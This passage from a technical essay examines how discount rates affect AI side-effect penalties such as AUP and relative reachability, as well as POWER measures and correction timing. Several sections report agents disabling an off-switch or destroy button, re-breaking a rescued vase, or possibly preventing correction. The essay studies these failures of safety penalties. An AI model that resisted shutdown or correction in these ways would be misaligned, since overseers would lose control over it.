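| 0.97 | 33 | 4.6 | 18 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 82 | 13 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 4.9 | 231 | 112 |

At a discount rate of γ = 0.9, the penalty for a five-step delay is three times the penalty for permanently losing a goal 20 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for the permanent loss is 17 times the penalty for the delay. The order changes at a γ of about 0.936, where both penalties are 4.1.

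Changing λ can't undo this reversal, because λ scales both penalties equally. Suppose the two actions would help equally with the robot's main task. At γ = 0.9, any λ high enough to stop the robot from losing the key also stops it from blocking the lamp. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could lower λ until the agent gets something done, which reduces the risk of an agent that isn't cautious enough. But a designer who tried this at γ = 0.9 would reach a λ at which the robot would lose the key but still not block the lamp.

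The order at γ = 0.9 would be correct if people cared so little about anything 20 steps away, because the shed would then matter less to them than five steps of lamplight. But if a designer picks γ for some other reason, such as faster learning, the penalty can protect the wrong things.

### How much can a reversible action cost?

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit on the cost of reversible changes. Suppose an agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every goal, the optimal values of the two states then differ by at most

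(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹

In the proof's worst case, an agent in the worse state walks k steps to the better one, earns nothing on the way, and then does as well as if it had started there. It keeps a fraction γᵏ of the better state's value, so it loses at most a fraction 1−γᵏ. The better state's value can't exceed 1/(1−γ).

This limit never exceeds k, however high γ is. If the agent can move in one step between the result of acting and the result of doing nothing, the penalty is at most 1 per goal. Turner shows that the average penalty over goals is strictly less than 1 if rewards have a continuous distribution. Blocking the lamp is penalized as much as a five-step delay can be. Its penalty, γ + γ² + … + γ⁵, is the limit for k = 5 multiplied by γ, because the action's effects begin one step later.

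A permanent loss is limited only by 1/(1−γ), the value of receiving the highest reward forever, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996. However far away a goal is, destroying it reduces value more than any fixed delay does if γ is high enough, but a more distant goal requires a higher γ. For a shed 200 steps away, losing the key reduces value more than blocking the lamp only when γ is above about 0.986.

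A lower γ also weakens the protection that reversibility gives. In another result from Turner's thesis, an agent acts for t steps before someone corrects its goal, and can then still return to its starting state within k steps. Whatever the correct goal is, the agent has lost at most a share 1−γᵗ⁺ᵏ of the difference between the best and worst it could have done. If t + k is 20, this limit is 18% at γ = 0.99 but 88% at γ = 0.9. So even though the agent can retrace its steps, at γ = 0.9 it may lose most of what it could have gained through the delay alone.

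### What normalizing the penalty does

Dividing by Scale(s) makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. It also makes the penalty for losing every auxiliary goal exactly λ, whatever the discount rate. Turner and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where reaching the goal cell earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, and with it any chance of auxiliary reward. The agent's total for that step was 1−λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished the task.

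For the household robot, the scaled penalty for blocking the lamp falls from 0.36 at γ = 0.9 to 0.03 at γ = 0.99, while the penalty for losing the key rises from 0.12 to 0.45. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for the delay caused by blocking the lamp approaches 0. The penalty for losing the key approaches 1/2, because the robot loses one of two equally valuable goals. The ranking of the two penalties still reverses at γ = 0.936, since both actions start from the same state and have the same Scale.

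Turner's thesis also considers multiplying the average penalty by 1−γ. As with POWER, this keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In that limit, delays add nothing to the penalty, and the penalty is larger for actions that remove more of the agent's long-run possibilities. Multiplying by 1−γ doesn't change the order of actions at any given discount rate, so it can't remove a reversal between two rates.

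The 2020 version of AUP has neither correction. It divides the penalty only by the number of auxiliary goals, so the penalty becomes stricter at the same λ as γ rises. With λ = 0.1 and auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for a single action can approach 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ would need to lower λ to keep the penalty from overwhelming the task, but lowering λ changes only the penalty's overall strength.

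### Penalizing changes in average value

AUP adds up the absolute change in value for each goal. Turner also tried a variant without the absolute value, which penalizes the agent for increasing its average optimal value and rewards it for reducing it. Under this variant, whenever a change in the discount rate reverses which of two states has the higher average optimal value, it also reverses which state the agent should avoid.

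Suppose that, in the earlier example of two options now or five options later, doing nothing leads to state A and acting leads to state B. The crossing point is γ = 1/2, so the variant penalizes the agent for moving to B when γ is above 1/2, rewards the move when γ is below 1/2, and neither penalizes nor rewards it when γ is exactly 1/2.

AUP's penalty is still positive at γ = 1/2, because some goals do better from A and others from B, and the absolute values stop these changes from cancelling. Turner proves that the average change AUP measures is always at least as large as the change in average optimal value. The variant and AUP produced the same policies in gridworld tests, but those tests used only γ = 0.996.

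### What the AUP experiments show about γ

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with its own possible side effect. In one, called Options, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. The default settings were γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals.

They then varied γ for a version of AUP that learns by trial and error. When γ was low, the agent faced a heavy penalty just for moving, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. Delaying a goal by one step reduces its value by a fraction 1−γ, or 10% at γ = 0.9 and 0.4% at γ = 0.996. Reaching the goal earned a reward of only 1, while ten moves that each delayed every auxiliary goal by one step would incur a total penalty of 0.67 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.03 at γ = 0.996, ignoring the discounting of the penalties themselves.

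In Options, the agent did best at a γ of about 0.996. Its performance fell as γ approached 1, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the extra experience needed to learn the auxiliary values. The upper limit therefore reflects the learning method, and an agent with exact auxiliary values might do as well or better at a higher γ. These runs are good evidence that a low γ makes AUP penalize ordinary movement, but they can't show how well AUP protects distant goals, since each episode lasted at most 20 steps.

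Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow, die and interact. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the experimenters measured its side effects by how much it disturbed green cells that its reward function ignored. AUP's single auxiliary goal came from a neural network trained to compress images of the world.

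| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without AUP |
|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier version | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Build patterns, with random growth | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% |

The AUP agent also collected 11% more task reward than the agent without a penalty when growth was random, but less when there were more green cells.

All of these runs used γ = 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. The experimenters varied the penalty weight, the number of auxiliary goals, the number of training worlds and the size of the compressed image, but not γ. Episodes could be much longer than this horizon, averaging about 780 steps for AUP agents in the worlds with more green cells.

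AUP may have worked despite the short horizon because the damage was nearby. The agent destroys cells next to it and can disturb moving patterns by walking up to them. At γ = 0.97, AUP penalizes destroying a goal up to 65 steps away more than a five-step delay, so nearby patterns could be well protected. The same setting might perform much worse if the important losses were hundreds of steps away.

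### Relative reachability, with and without discounting

Relative reachability, a penalty that predates AUP, uses states instead of reward functions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty for being in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, as

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

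In a deterministic world, the reachability R(s; x) is 0 if the agent can't get from s to x, and otherwise γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps from s to x. The penalty counts only decreases in reachability. The rate γᵣ is separate from the one the agent uses for planning. At γᵣ = 1, R(s; x) is 1 for every state the agent can reach, however many steps it takes.

A penalty on lost empowerment would miss some damage. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, although nobody could eat the sushi any more. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so newly reachable states can't compensate for lost ones.

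Treat "lamp on" and "shed open" as two states, and count steps from the moment of choice. Before dividing by the number of states, these two contribute:

| γᵣ | Blocking the lamp | Losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

For γᵣ below 1, the numbers are the AUP penalties multiplied by 1−γ, so the crossing point is again 0.936. Without discounting, the penalty includes only the permanent loss, not the delay.

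Discounting also affects how the penalty grows with damage. Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. Compared with leaving both intact, the penalty is (1+γᵣ)/4 for breaking one vase and (1+2γᵣ)/4 for breaking both. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking both is 1.5 times the penalty for breaking one. At γᵣ = 0.1, it is only about 1.1 times as large, because most of the penalty comes from losing access to the state the agent was in.

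Discounting had its clearest experimental effect in a small world where a vase on a conveyor belt would fall and break if left alone. The agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The baseline was the state the world would have been in if the agent had never acted. With a discount factor of γᵣ = 0.99, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. With γᵣ = 1, the agent left the vase off the belt.

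At γᵣ = 0.99, rescuing the vase put some states a few steps further away, including those with a broken vase. The agent was penalized for this at every step until it restored the original course of events. Without discounting, the agent could still reach those states, so the rescue incurred no penalty to escape. A small change in γᵣ thus determined whether the vase survived. Discounting made little difference in two other worlds, one with a sushi belt and one with a heavy box.

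The undiscounted penalty avoids this failure only because it ignores delay. A robot that put a box in front of a light switch would receive no penalty, whether moving the box took five steps or 5,000. A 5,000-step obstacle is permanent for most practical purposes, so a designer who wants to discourage it needs some discounting or a time limit.

### Effects that arrive late

Now suppose the household robot opens a valve, releasing water that will ruin a storeroom 200 steps later. An auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends using the storeroom, which it could do from now on if the valve stayed closed.

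If nobody can close the valve again, AUP penalizes the robot as soon as it opens the valve. But the penalty includes only the steps from 200 onward, and their share of the total weight is γ²⁰⁰, which is 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and less than a billionth at γ = 0.9. The penalty is about 13 at γ = 0.99 and practically zero at γ = 0.9, although the storeroom is equally ruined either way.

AUP has another problem if the robot can close the valve in one step. After opening it, a robot whose goal was to use the storeroom would close it at once and lose only one step of use, so the penalty is at most 1. The actual robot leaves the valve open and continues its main task. At each step, AUP compares working with doing nothing. The valve stays open either way, so when the storeroom floods at step 200, the penalty never includes the rest of the loss.

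This happens because AUP resets its baseline at every step, a method Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. They chose it because a baseline that assumes the agent never acted can lead the agent to undo its own good work, as with the rescued vase. The stepwise baseline also doesn't penalize doing nothing, and it avoids penalizing the same effect repeatedly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, in a penalty that applies only to harmful changes.

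Turner and colleagues found the problem in a gridworld where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. They imagine a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. They calculate that disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, compared with 1/(1−γ) if the alternative were shutdown, which is 250 at γ = 0.996. Under their definitions, however, the penalty should be 0, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch stays on just as long. In the experiment, the version of AUP without a predictive model disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

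### Comparing predicted futures

The proposed remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare this with doing nothing from the start. These predictions are called inaction rollouts. In the valve example, the rollout that begins with opening the valve ends in a flood and the other doesn't, so the robot is penalized for the flood when it opens the valve.

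Turner and colleagues ran their rollouts to step 9 and compared the auxiliary values there. With this change, AUP left the off-switch alone and passed all five gridworld tests. They report that the length of the rollout didn't matter as long as the rollout included the relevant events. Those events came within a few steps in the gridworlds, but a nine-step rollout would include the open valve and not the flood. The auxiliary values would still be calculated as if the robot could close the valve in time.

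Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every step instead of at a single one. They give step k a weight of (1−γ)γᵏ, so every effect counts to some degree, but the steps from 200 on have a total weight of only γ²⁰⁰. This discount applies even if the reachability measure has none (γᵣ = 1). With γ = 0.9, a permanent loss that begins at step 200 would still add almost nothing to the penalty.

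Rollouts also need a model of the environment that can simulate doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model, and their step-by-step formula for the comparison assumes a deterministic world. Relative reachability also requires computing the distance between every pair of states, which is a million ordered pairs in a world with 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact method is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, so it could run in SafeLife, which has billions of states, though that version did not use rollouts.

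Even perfect rollouts miss some late effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to leave for a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives the penalty then. Once the agent is outside, the open door is part of the new baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under AUP, closing it would add a second penalty, because saving the vase is also a change from what would happen if the agent did nothing.

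Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. In that baseline, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. Their method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a deterministic world, this method creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability, so the delay-or-destroy reversal remains.

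A baseline from the start of the episode also can't protect against an agent's short-sightedness. The agent receives the penalty for late damage when the damage occurs, and an agent that plans at γ = 0.9 gives a penalty 200 steps away less than a billionth of its full weight. The discounting happens in the agent's planning, rather than inside the penalty as it does with rollouts.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) regards the choice of baseline as unsolved. An agent should undo some of its effects, such as by closing a door it opened, but it should not break a vase it has rescued. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo anything, while the baseline from the start encourages the agent to undo both effects. Rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete could protect the vase, but it would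 also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe or informative. A car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, so a penalty measured against that crash is a poor guide to good driving. In chaotic environments, almost any action changes the future greatly, and a strong penalty may stop the agent from acting at all. Looking further ahead could make this worse, because small differences have more time to grow. A higher γ or a longer rollout may therefore make the penalty count more late damage but also more irrelevant change.

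### Adjusting the penalty weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the penalty easier to apply outside gridworlds. It keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline action but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple safety check or anything else that gives each action a number. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline action.

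Their method also adjusts λ after each action, raising it if the observed harm exceeds a target rate and lowering it if it doesn't. If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the baseline action, and that action is safe, the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets.

This settles how to choose λ, but not how to choose γ. If the overseers' scores were AUP's auxiliary values at γ = 0.9, λ would rise until the household robot stopped losing keys. If losing keys and blocking lamps were equally useful to the robot, it would also have stopped blocking lamps by then. Other overseers may have no explicit discount rate, but their scores still depend on how far ahead they look. A code reviewer who checks only whether today's tests pass will give a good score to a change that passes them but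 breaks the software next month.

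## Should power be stated relative to a horizon, and whose horizon?

Adjusting the penalty weight during use doesn't set the time parameter, so somebody still has to choose it. The five main proposals are to attach a date to every score, use the agent's own discount rate, let the horizon grow without limit, keep only the rankings that hold throughout a range of values, or use the horizon of the people affected. The best choice depends largely on what the score is for.

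### Attach a date to every score

Ordinary claims about ability already involve a time. A student may be able to reach Paris by Friday but not by tomorrow. If power is also stated relative to a horizon, a ranking reversal is no more puzzling than one runner being faster over 100 metres and another over 10 kilometres. It can be true both that state A, with two options now, gives more choice at step 1 and that state B, with five options later, gives more from step 2 on.

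Some formal theories already make power relative to time. Balzer (1992) builds a theory of social power for small groups from causation, behaviour, intention and preference, and makes all four relative to time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* scores a person's power over a window of T steps, during which the person's goal stays fixed. The window is one interaction between a person and a robot, so the cut-off is the end of that interaction.

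A full statement of an agent's power specifies both when the agent has the power and when the result is due. n-step empowerment fixes only the gap between these times, so the due date moves as the agent acts. Suppose the boat from the earlier example starts on the west bank and must be in position at step 8. It can be at any of four docks then, and it keeps that choice until its last crossing, so its power over step 8 stays at 2 bits until then. But its eight-step empowerment drops to 1 bit whenever it reaches the east bank, because eight steps later it will be on the east bank again, where there are only two docks.

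In a deterministic world, an agent's power over what happens by a fixed date can never rise, because every outcome it can still bring about by then was also available to it earlier.

Stating a horizon with every power score doesn't help anyone choose. Someone who knows exactly what A and B offer at every step must still decide how much each step matters. A penalty on power has the same problem, because an agent can subtract only one number from its reward.

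### Use the agent's own discount rate

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an "arbitrary choice of horizon" and ignores the agent's discount rate, which POWER uses. If power is the ability to achieve one's goals, an agent's patience affects how much a position is worth to it. Harris likewise interprets POWER as the value of a state to an agent with a particular planning horizon.

The objection is fair when researchers choose three steps because ten would take too long to compute. It is weaker against empowerment in general, since Ji and colleagues derive their stopping time from γ. POWER also needs a source for its γ. A planning algorithm has γ in its code, but a person or a company has no single value that an observer could look up.

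Using each agent's own discount rate also means that two agents in the same state can differ in power. Suppose an impatient agent has γ = 0.3 and a patient one has γ = 0.9. In state B, the impatient agent has a POWER of 0.6 and the patient one has 0.8. In state A, both have 0.667. If the impatient agent starts in B and the patient one in A, both gain POWER by swapping places, although the world offers the same options. An agent in B could also gain POWER just by becoming more patient.

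This makes sense if POWER measures how well a position serves the agent, but less sense for an overseer worried about what the agent might do to others. If B's five terminal states are five ways of damaging a power grid, the agent picks the same one at every discount rate, so the agent's impatience is no reason for the grid's operator to worry less.

An overseer may not know the agent's γ either. To compare A with B, the overseer needs to know only whether γ is above or below the crossing point at 1/2. But other pairs of states can have different crossing points, so an estimate of γ that settles one comparison may be too rough to settle the next.

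### Let the horizon grow without limit

Taking the limit as γ approaches 1 removes the need to choose a value for γ. POWER always has this limit, but n-step empowerment may not have one as n grows. Another, practical argument for long horizons is that people want very different things this week, but most long-term plans require them to stay alive, keep their health and avoid irreversible mistakes. A long-horizon score might therefore depend less on guesses about what anyone wants.

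However, the limit gives no weight to anything temporary, including a human life. In the comments on Harris's first post, a reader asks whether counting options would make babies more powerful than adults. Harris agrees that it would, and suggests an experiment in which the agent enters a "death" state after a set number of turns and can never leave.

Suppose a free person has ten new options at each of the next 100 steps and then dies. A prisoner has only one option at each step and dies at the same time. With independent uniform rewards, the prisoner's POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate, and the free person's is

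1/2 + (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) × (10/11 − 1/2)

This is 0.76 at γ = 0.99 but 0.504 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the two people tie, along with everyone else who will eventually die. A designer could give the world a different final state for each way a life might go, but then the score would measure only what people leave behind.

A better repair is to use the ranking just below γ = 1, where the free person is still ahead. With independent uniform rewards, the ranking always stops changing as γ approaches 1. But it can favor unreasonably long waits. Suppose one position offers ten terminal states now, and another offers eleven after 1,000 steps without any choice. The second position ranks higher once the effective horizon exceeds about 54,500 steps, but few decisions need a horizon that long.

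### Keep only the rankings that hold throughout a range

People who disagree about γ can still agree about some rankings. For example, Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent and identically distributed, a state whose options include a relabelled copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as the other state at every discount rate. Someone who relies only on rankings that hold throughout a stated range of γ doesn't need to defend any particular value in that range.

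The cost is that many pairs go unranked. Take A, B and state C, which has five options at each of steps 2 to 10 and none afterwards:

| Range of γ | Rankings by POWER that hold throughout |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | B above C, C above A |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | B above A, A above C |
| 0.3 to 0.99 | B above C only |

B ranks above C at every γ between 0 and 1, because it has the same early options and keeps its choice for good. A can't be ranked against either of them over the widest range. Rankings therefore depend partly on the choice of range, as they did before on the choice of γ. A ranking that holds throughout a range may also reflect a negligible difference at some values of γ. At γ = 0.3, for example, B leads C by only about 0.000002.

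An agent can't maximize a score that leaves pairs unranked, but an overseer can still use such a score as a safeguard. For example, the overseer could require human approval for any action that raises an agent's POWER at some discount rate in the range. With a range of 0.3 to 0.99, moving from A to B would need approval because it raises POWER at every rate above 1/2. Widening the range would produce more requests for approval. Whether the safeguard is useful depends on how many harmless actions also raise POWER at some rate in the range.

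### Use the horizon of the people affected

If a measure is meant to protect people, their own timescale seems more relevant than the agent's. Heitzig and Potham take this approach, but they justify γ_h, the discount on delayed goals, differently from γ_r, the discount on people's later power.

They discount delayed goals because a goal can become irrelevant before the person attains it. Researchers could therefore, in principle, measure γ_h. Suppose a goal has a 1% chance of lapsing at each step. The chance that it still matters after d steps is 0.99ᵈ, which is the discount at γ_h = 0.99. A person's discounted capability is then the probability of attaining the goal while still wanting it. If each step is a day, such goals last 100 days on average.

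A single discount rate doesn't suit goals with very different time spans. At 0.99 per day, a career goal ten years away keeps less than a trillionth of its weight, while a wish for lunch tomorrow keeps 99%. Each goal could have its own rate, but the robot would then need to know how long different goals last, which defeats part of the measure's purpose.

For γ_r, they use an impatience axiom, which counts moving power from a later step to an earlier one as an improvement. They treat it as standard and don't argue for it separately. The reason for γ_h doesn't apply to γ_r, because people alive in a century will have their own goals, which won't have lapsed. If each step is a year, power a century from now has 37% of the weight of power today at γ_r = 0.99, and less than 0.003% at γ_r = 0.9.

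Other parts of the formula limit how far a robot can trade later power against present power. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham consider two people over two periods. They want the robot to prefer that the two people take turns, one having 2 bits of power while the other has 1, over both having 1 bit in the first period and 2 in the second. Each person's total is the same either way, so the preference is purely for a steadier combined level of power across time.

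The same feature makes a distant catastrophe count for more than its discounted weight suggests. With one person, and the formula's other parameters set to 1, the long-term score is

L = −log₂ (2^(−P₀) + γ_r 2^(−P₁) + γ_r² 2^(−P₂) + …)

where Pₖ is the person's power in bits after k steps. Suppose the person would normally have 10 bits forever, but a robot's action will reduce this to 0 bits from step 200 on. At γ_r = 0.99, those later steps have only 13% of the total weight, yet the score falls by 7.1 bits, compared with 10 bits if the loss were immediate. At γ_r = 0.9, it falls by about a millionth of a bit. Strong aversion to disempowerment can therefore make up for moderate discounting, but not for steep discounting.

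A higher γ_r also has the drawback that a robot giving more weight to people's future power will disable its own destroy button in more cases. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable both its pause and destroy buttons. If its help gives a person 10 extra bits of power and the person pauses it with a probability of 5% at each step, then by their approximation for people who have a lot of power either way, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the person to press it with a probability below about 1% per step at γ_r = 0.9, or about 0.1% at γ_r = 0.99.

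People also differ in how long they can expect to live. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining across people, with a discount rate that could reflect life expectancy. With yearly steps, a designer might use 0.98 for someone who expects to live another 50 years and 0.9 for someone who expects another ten. If both have the same steady power and the other parameters are 1, a permanent loss of one bit counts five times as much for the first person. This is defensible because the loss is expected to last five times as long, but it is also a decision about whom to protect. Their main version combines across people first, partly because this gives a measure of everyone's present power, which they can use to compare generations.

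Estimating γ_h from behaviour would add another risk, because an AI system that made people more impatient would also make the loss of their long-term options look less serious. A rate that designers fix in advance avoids this problem, but it may not match what people care about.

### Delayed specification games

For safety penalties, the time parameter can be based on when the designers will correct the agent's goal. Turner describes AUP as part of a repeated exchange in which the designers specify a reward function, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct any mistakes they notice. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, correcting its reward function won't undo the damage. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue whatever goal it receives next.

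Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this into a formal problem called a delayed specification game:

1. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible goals, but doesn't know which one is correct.
2. It acts without learning anything more about the goal until some random time t.
3. At time t, a human reveals the correct goal, and the agent pursues it optimally from then on.

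They prove that the agent's expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1−γ, is the average over t, and over where the agent might be, of

(1−γ) × [discounted average reward from step 0 to step t] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ, γ)

Average reward here means reward averaged over the goals the designers might have. The formula uses the agent's POWER at the moment of correction, so POWER the agent gains and loses before then doesn't count.

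Both time parameters in the formula can describe people. The time t depends on how quickly they notice and correct mistakes, and the discount rate γ reflects how much they care about later results.

If the designers know only the average time until correction, Turner and colleagues recommend a constant probability p of correction at each step, equal to 1 divided by that average. Among the distributions with a given average, this one assumes the least about anything else. The game then reduces to ordinary planning with a discount rate of (1−p)γ and a reward in each state of

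(1−p) × average reward + p × average optimal value

With γ = 0.99, an average wait of 10 steps gives a planning rate of 0.891 and an effective horizon of about 9 steps. An average wait of 100 steps gives 0.980 and about 50 steps. Designers can estimate the horizon from how often they review the agent's behaviour, so they don't have to choose it arbitrarily.

### If the correction comes late

Turner and colleagues give the example of an empty restaurant preparing for customers before they order. Suppose a kitchen robot can stock either fresh food or tins. Fresh food allows any of five dishes if the order arrives within ten steps, but only one dish after that. Tins always allow two. Waiting earns nothing, and each dish has an independent uniform reward, which the robot receives at every step once it has made that dish.

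The robot's POWER when the order arrives is 5/6 with fresh food, 1/2 with spoiled food and 2/3 with tins. The table averages these values over arrival times, with earlier arrivals weighted more heavily according to γ = 0.99:

| Average wait for the order (steps) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Tins | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

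The ranking reverses when the average wait is about 17 steps. If the designers expect orders after 10 steps but they take 50, the robot stocks food that usually spoils before anyone arrives.

A designer who expects correction too soon also makes the agent put too much weight on its options relative to its task. In a version of the solution that resembles AUP, the weight on lost ability is p/(1−p), where p is the chance of correction at each step. This weight is 0.11 if the average wait is 10 steps and 0.01 if it is 100. If the average wait is really 100 steps, an agent built for 10 gives up too much reward to protect its options, which may not last until the correction comes.

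A later correction calls for less protection because the agent spends more of its time pursuing average reward, and discounting has already reduced the weight of the correct goal by the time it arrives. Turner and colleagues point out that if correction never comes, the agent can do no better than maximize average reward. But this assumes that the average includes everything the designers might care about. A real task reward may leave out the vase, and then a late correction gives the agent more time to break things.

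Late correction loses value even if the agent can undo everything. At γ = 0.99, Turner's limit on this loss rises from 18% to 45% if correction and return together take 60 steps instead of 20.

A fixed review date leads to different behaviour from a constant chance of correction. If a robot knows that its goal will arrive on Friday, it can give up options on Monday as long as it recovers them by Friday. With a constant chance of correction, any time without those options is risky because the goal could arrive then. A constant chance is also a poor model of scheduled reviews. If the average wait is a week, then on Friday morning the robot would still expect to wait another week. The general formula allows either kind of timing, but the simple planning rule with discount rate (1−p)γ requires a constant chance.

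Both versions assume that the agent can't influence when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it, or travel so far that they can't easily reach it. Greater POWER could then make correction less likely, so designers couldn't treat its timing as independent of the agent's behaviour.

Their experiments tested only one correction time, step 10 of a 20-step episode, at γ = 0.996. They compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty, using 1,000 random goals as possible corrections. AUP did better for 78% of goals in Options, the world with the crate, but for only 49% in Damage, where the agent can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers don't know why the results differ. In both worlds, AUP scored far higher when the correct goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and only slightly lower when the correct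 goal was the exact opposite. These results support using AUP to prepare for correction at step 10, but the experiments didn't test what happens if the correction comes later than expected.

### Comparing this with several discount rates

Knowing the correction time doesn't always determine which side effect is worse. Suppose the household robot blocks the lamp or loses the key to the shed, then stays where it is until its correct goal arrives. Either action has the same effect whether the goal arrives at step 10 or step 1,000. A later correction discounts both losses by the same factor, so which loss is larger still depends on γ, and the order reverses at about γ = 0.936.

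A designer could therefore estimate the correction time from the review schedule and report the penalty at several values of γ. Between 0.95 and 0.99, losing the key always carries the larger penalty, so the designer doesn't need to choose a value within that range. If the range extends down to 0.9, the order changes within it, and the designer has to ask whether people would rather lose five steps of lamplight or all future use of the shed.

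The agent still needs one penalty for each action. One cautious option is to use the largest penalty produced by any discount rate in the range. With AUP's scaling and a range from 0.9 to 0.99, this would give the agent a substantial reason to avoid both actions. But a range that includes low values of γ would also bring back heavy penalties for ordinary movement. Using several discount rates also takes more computation. With 30 auxiliary goals and five discount rates, the agent needs 150 value functions instead of 30.

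After a few corrections, designers can also compare the assumed wait with the actual one and adjust p. They can't check γ in the same way, because a record of when people corrected an agent doesn't show how much they mind waiting for what they want. It is therefore more reasonable to use a single estimate for p and a range for γ.
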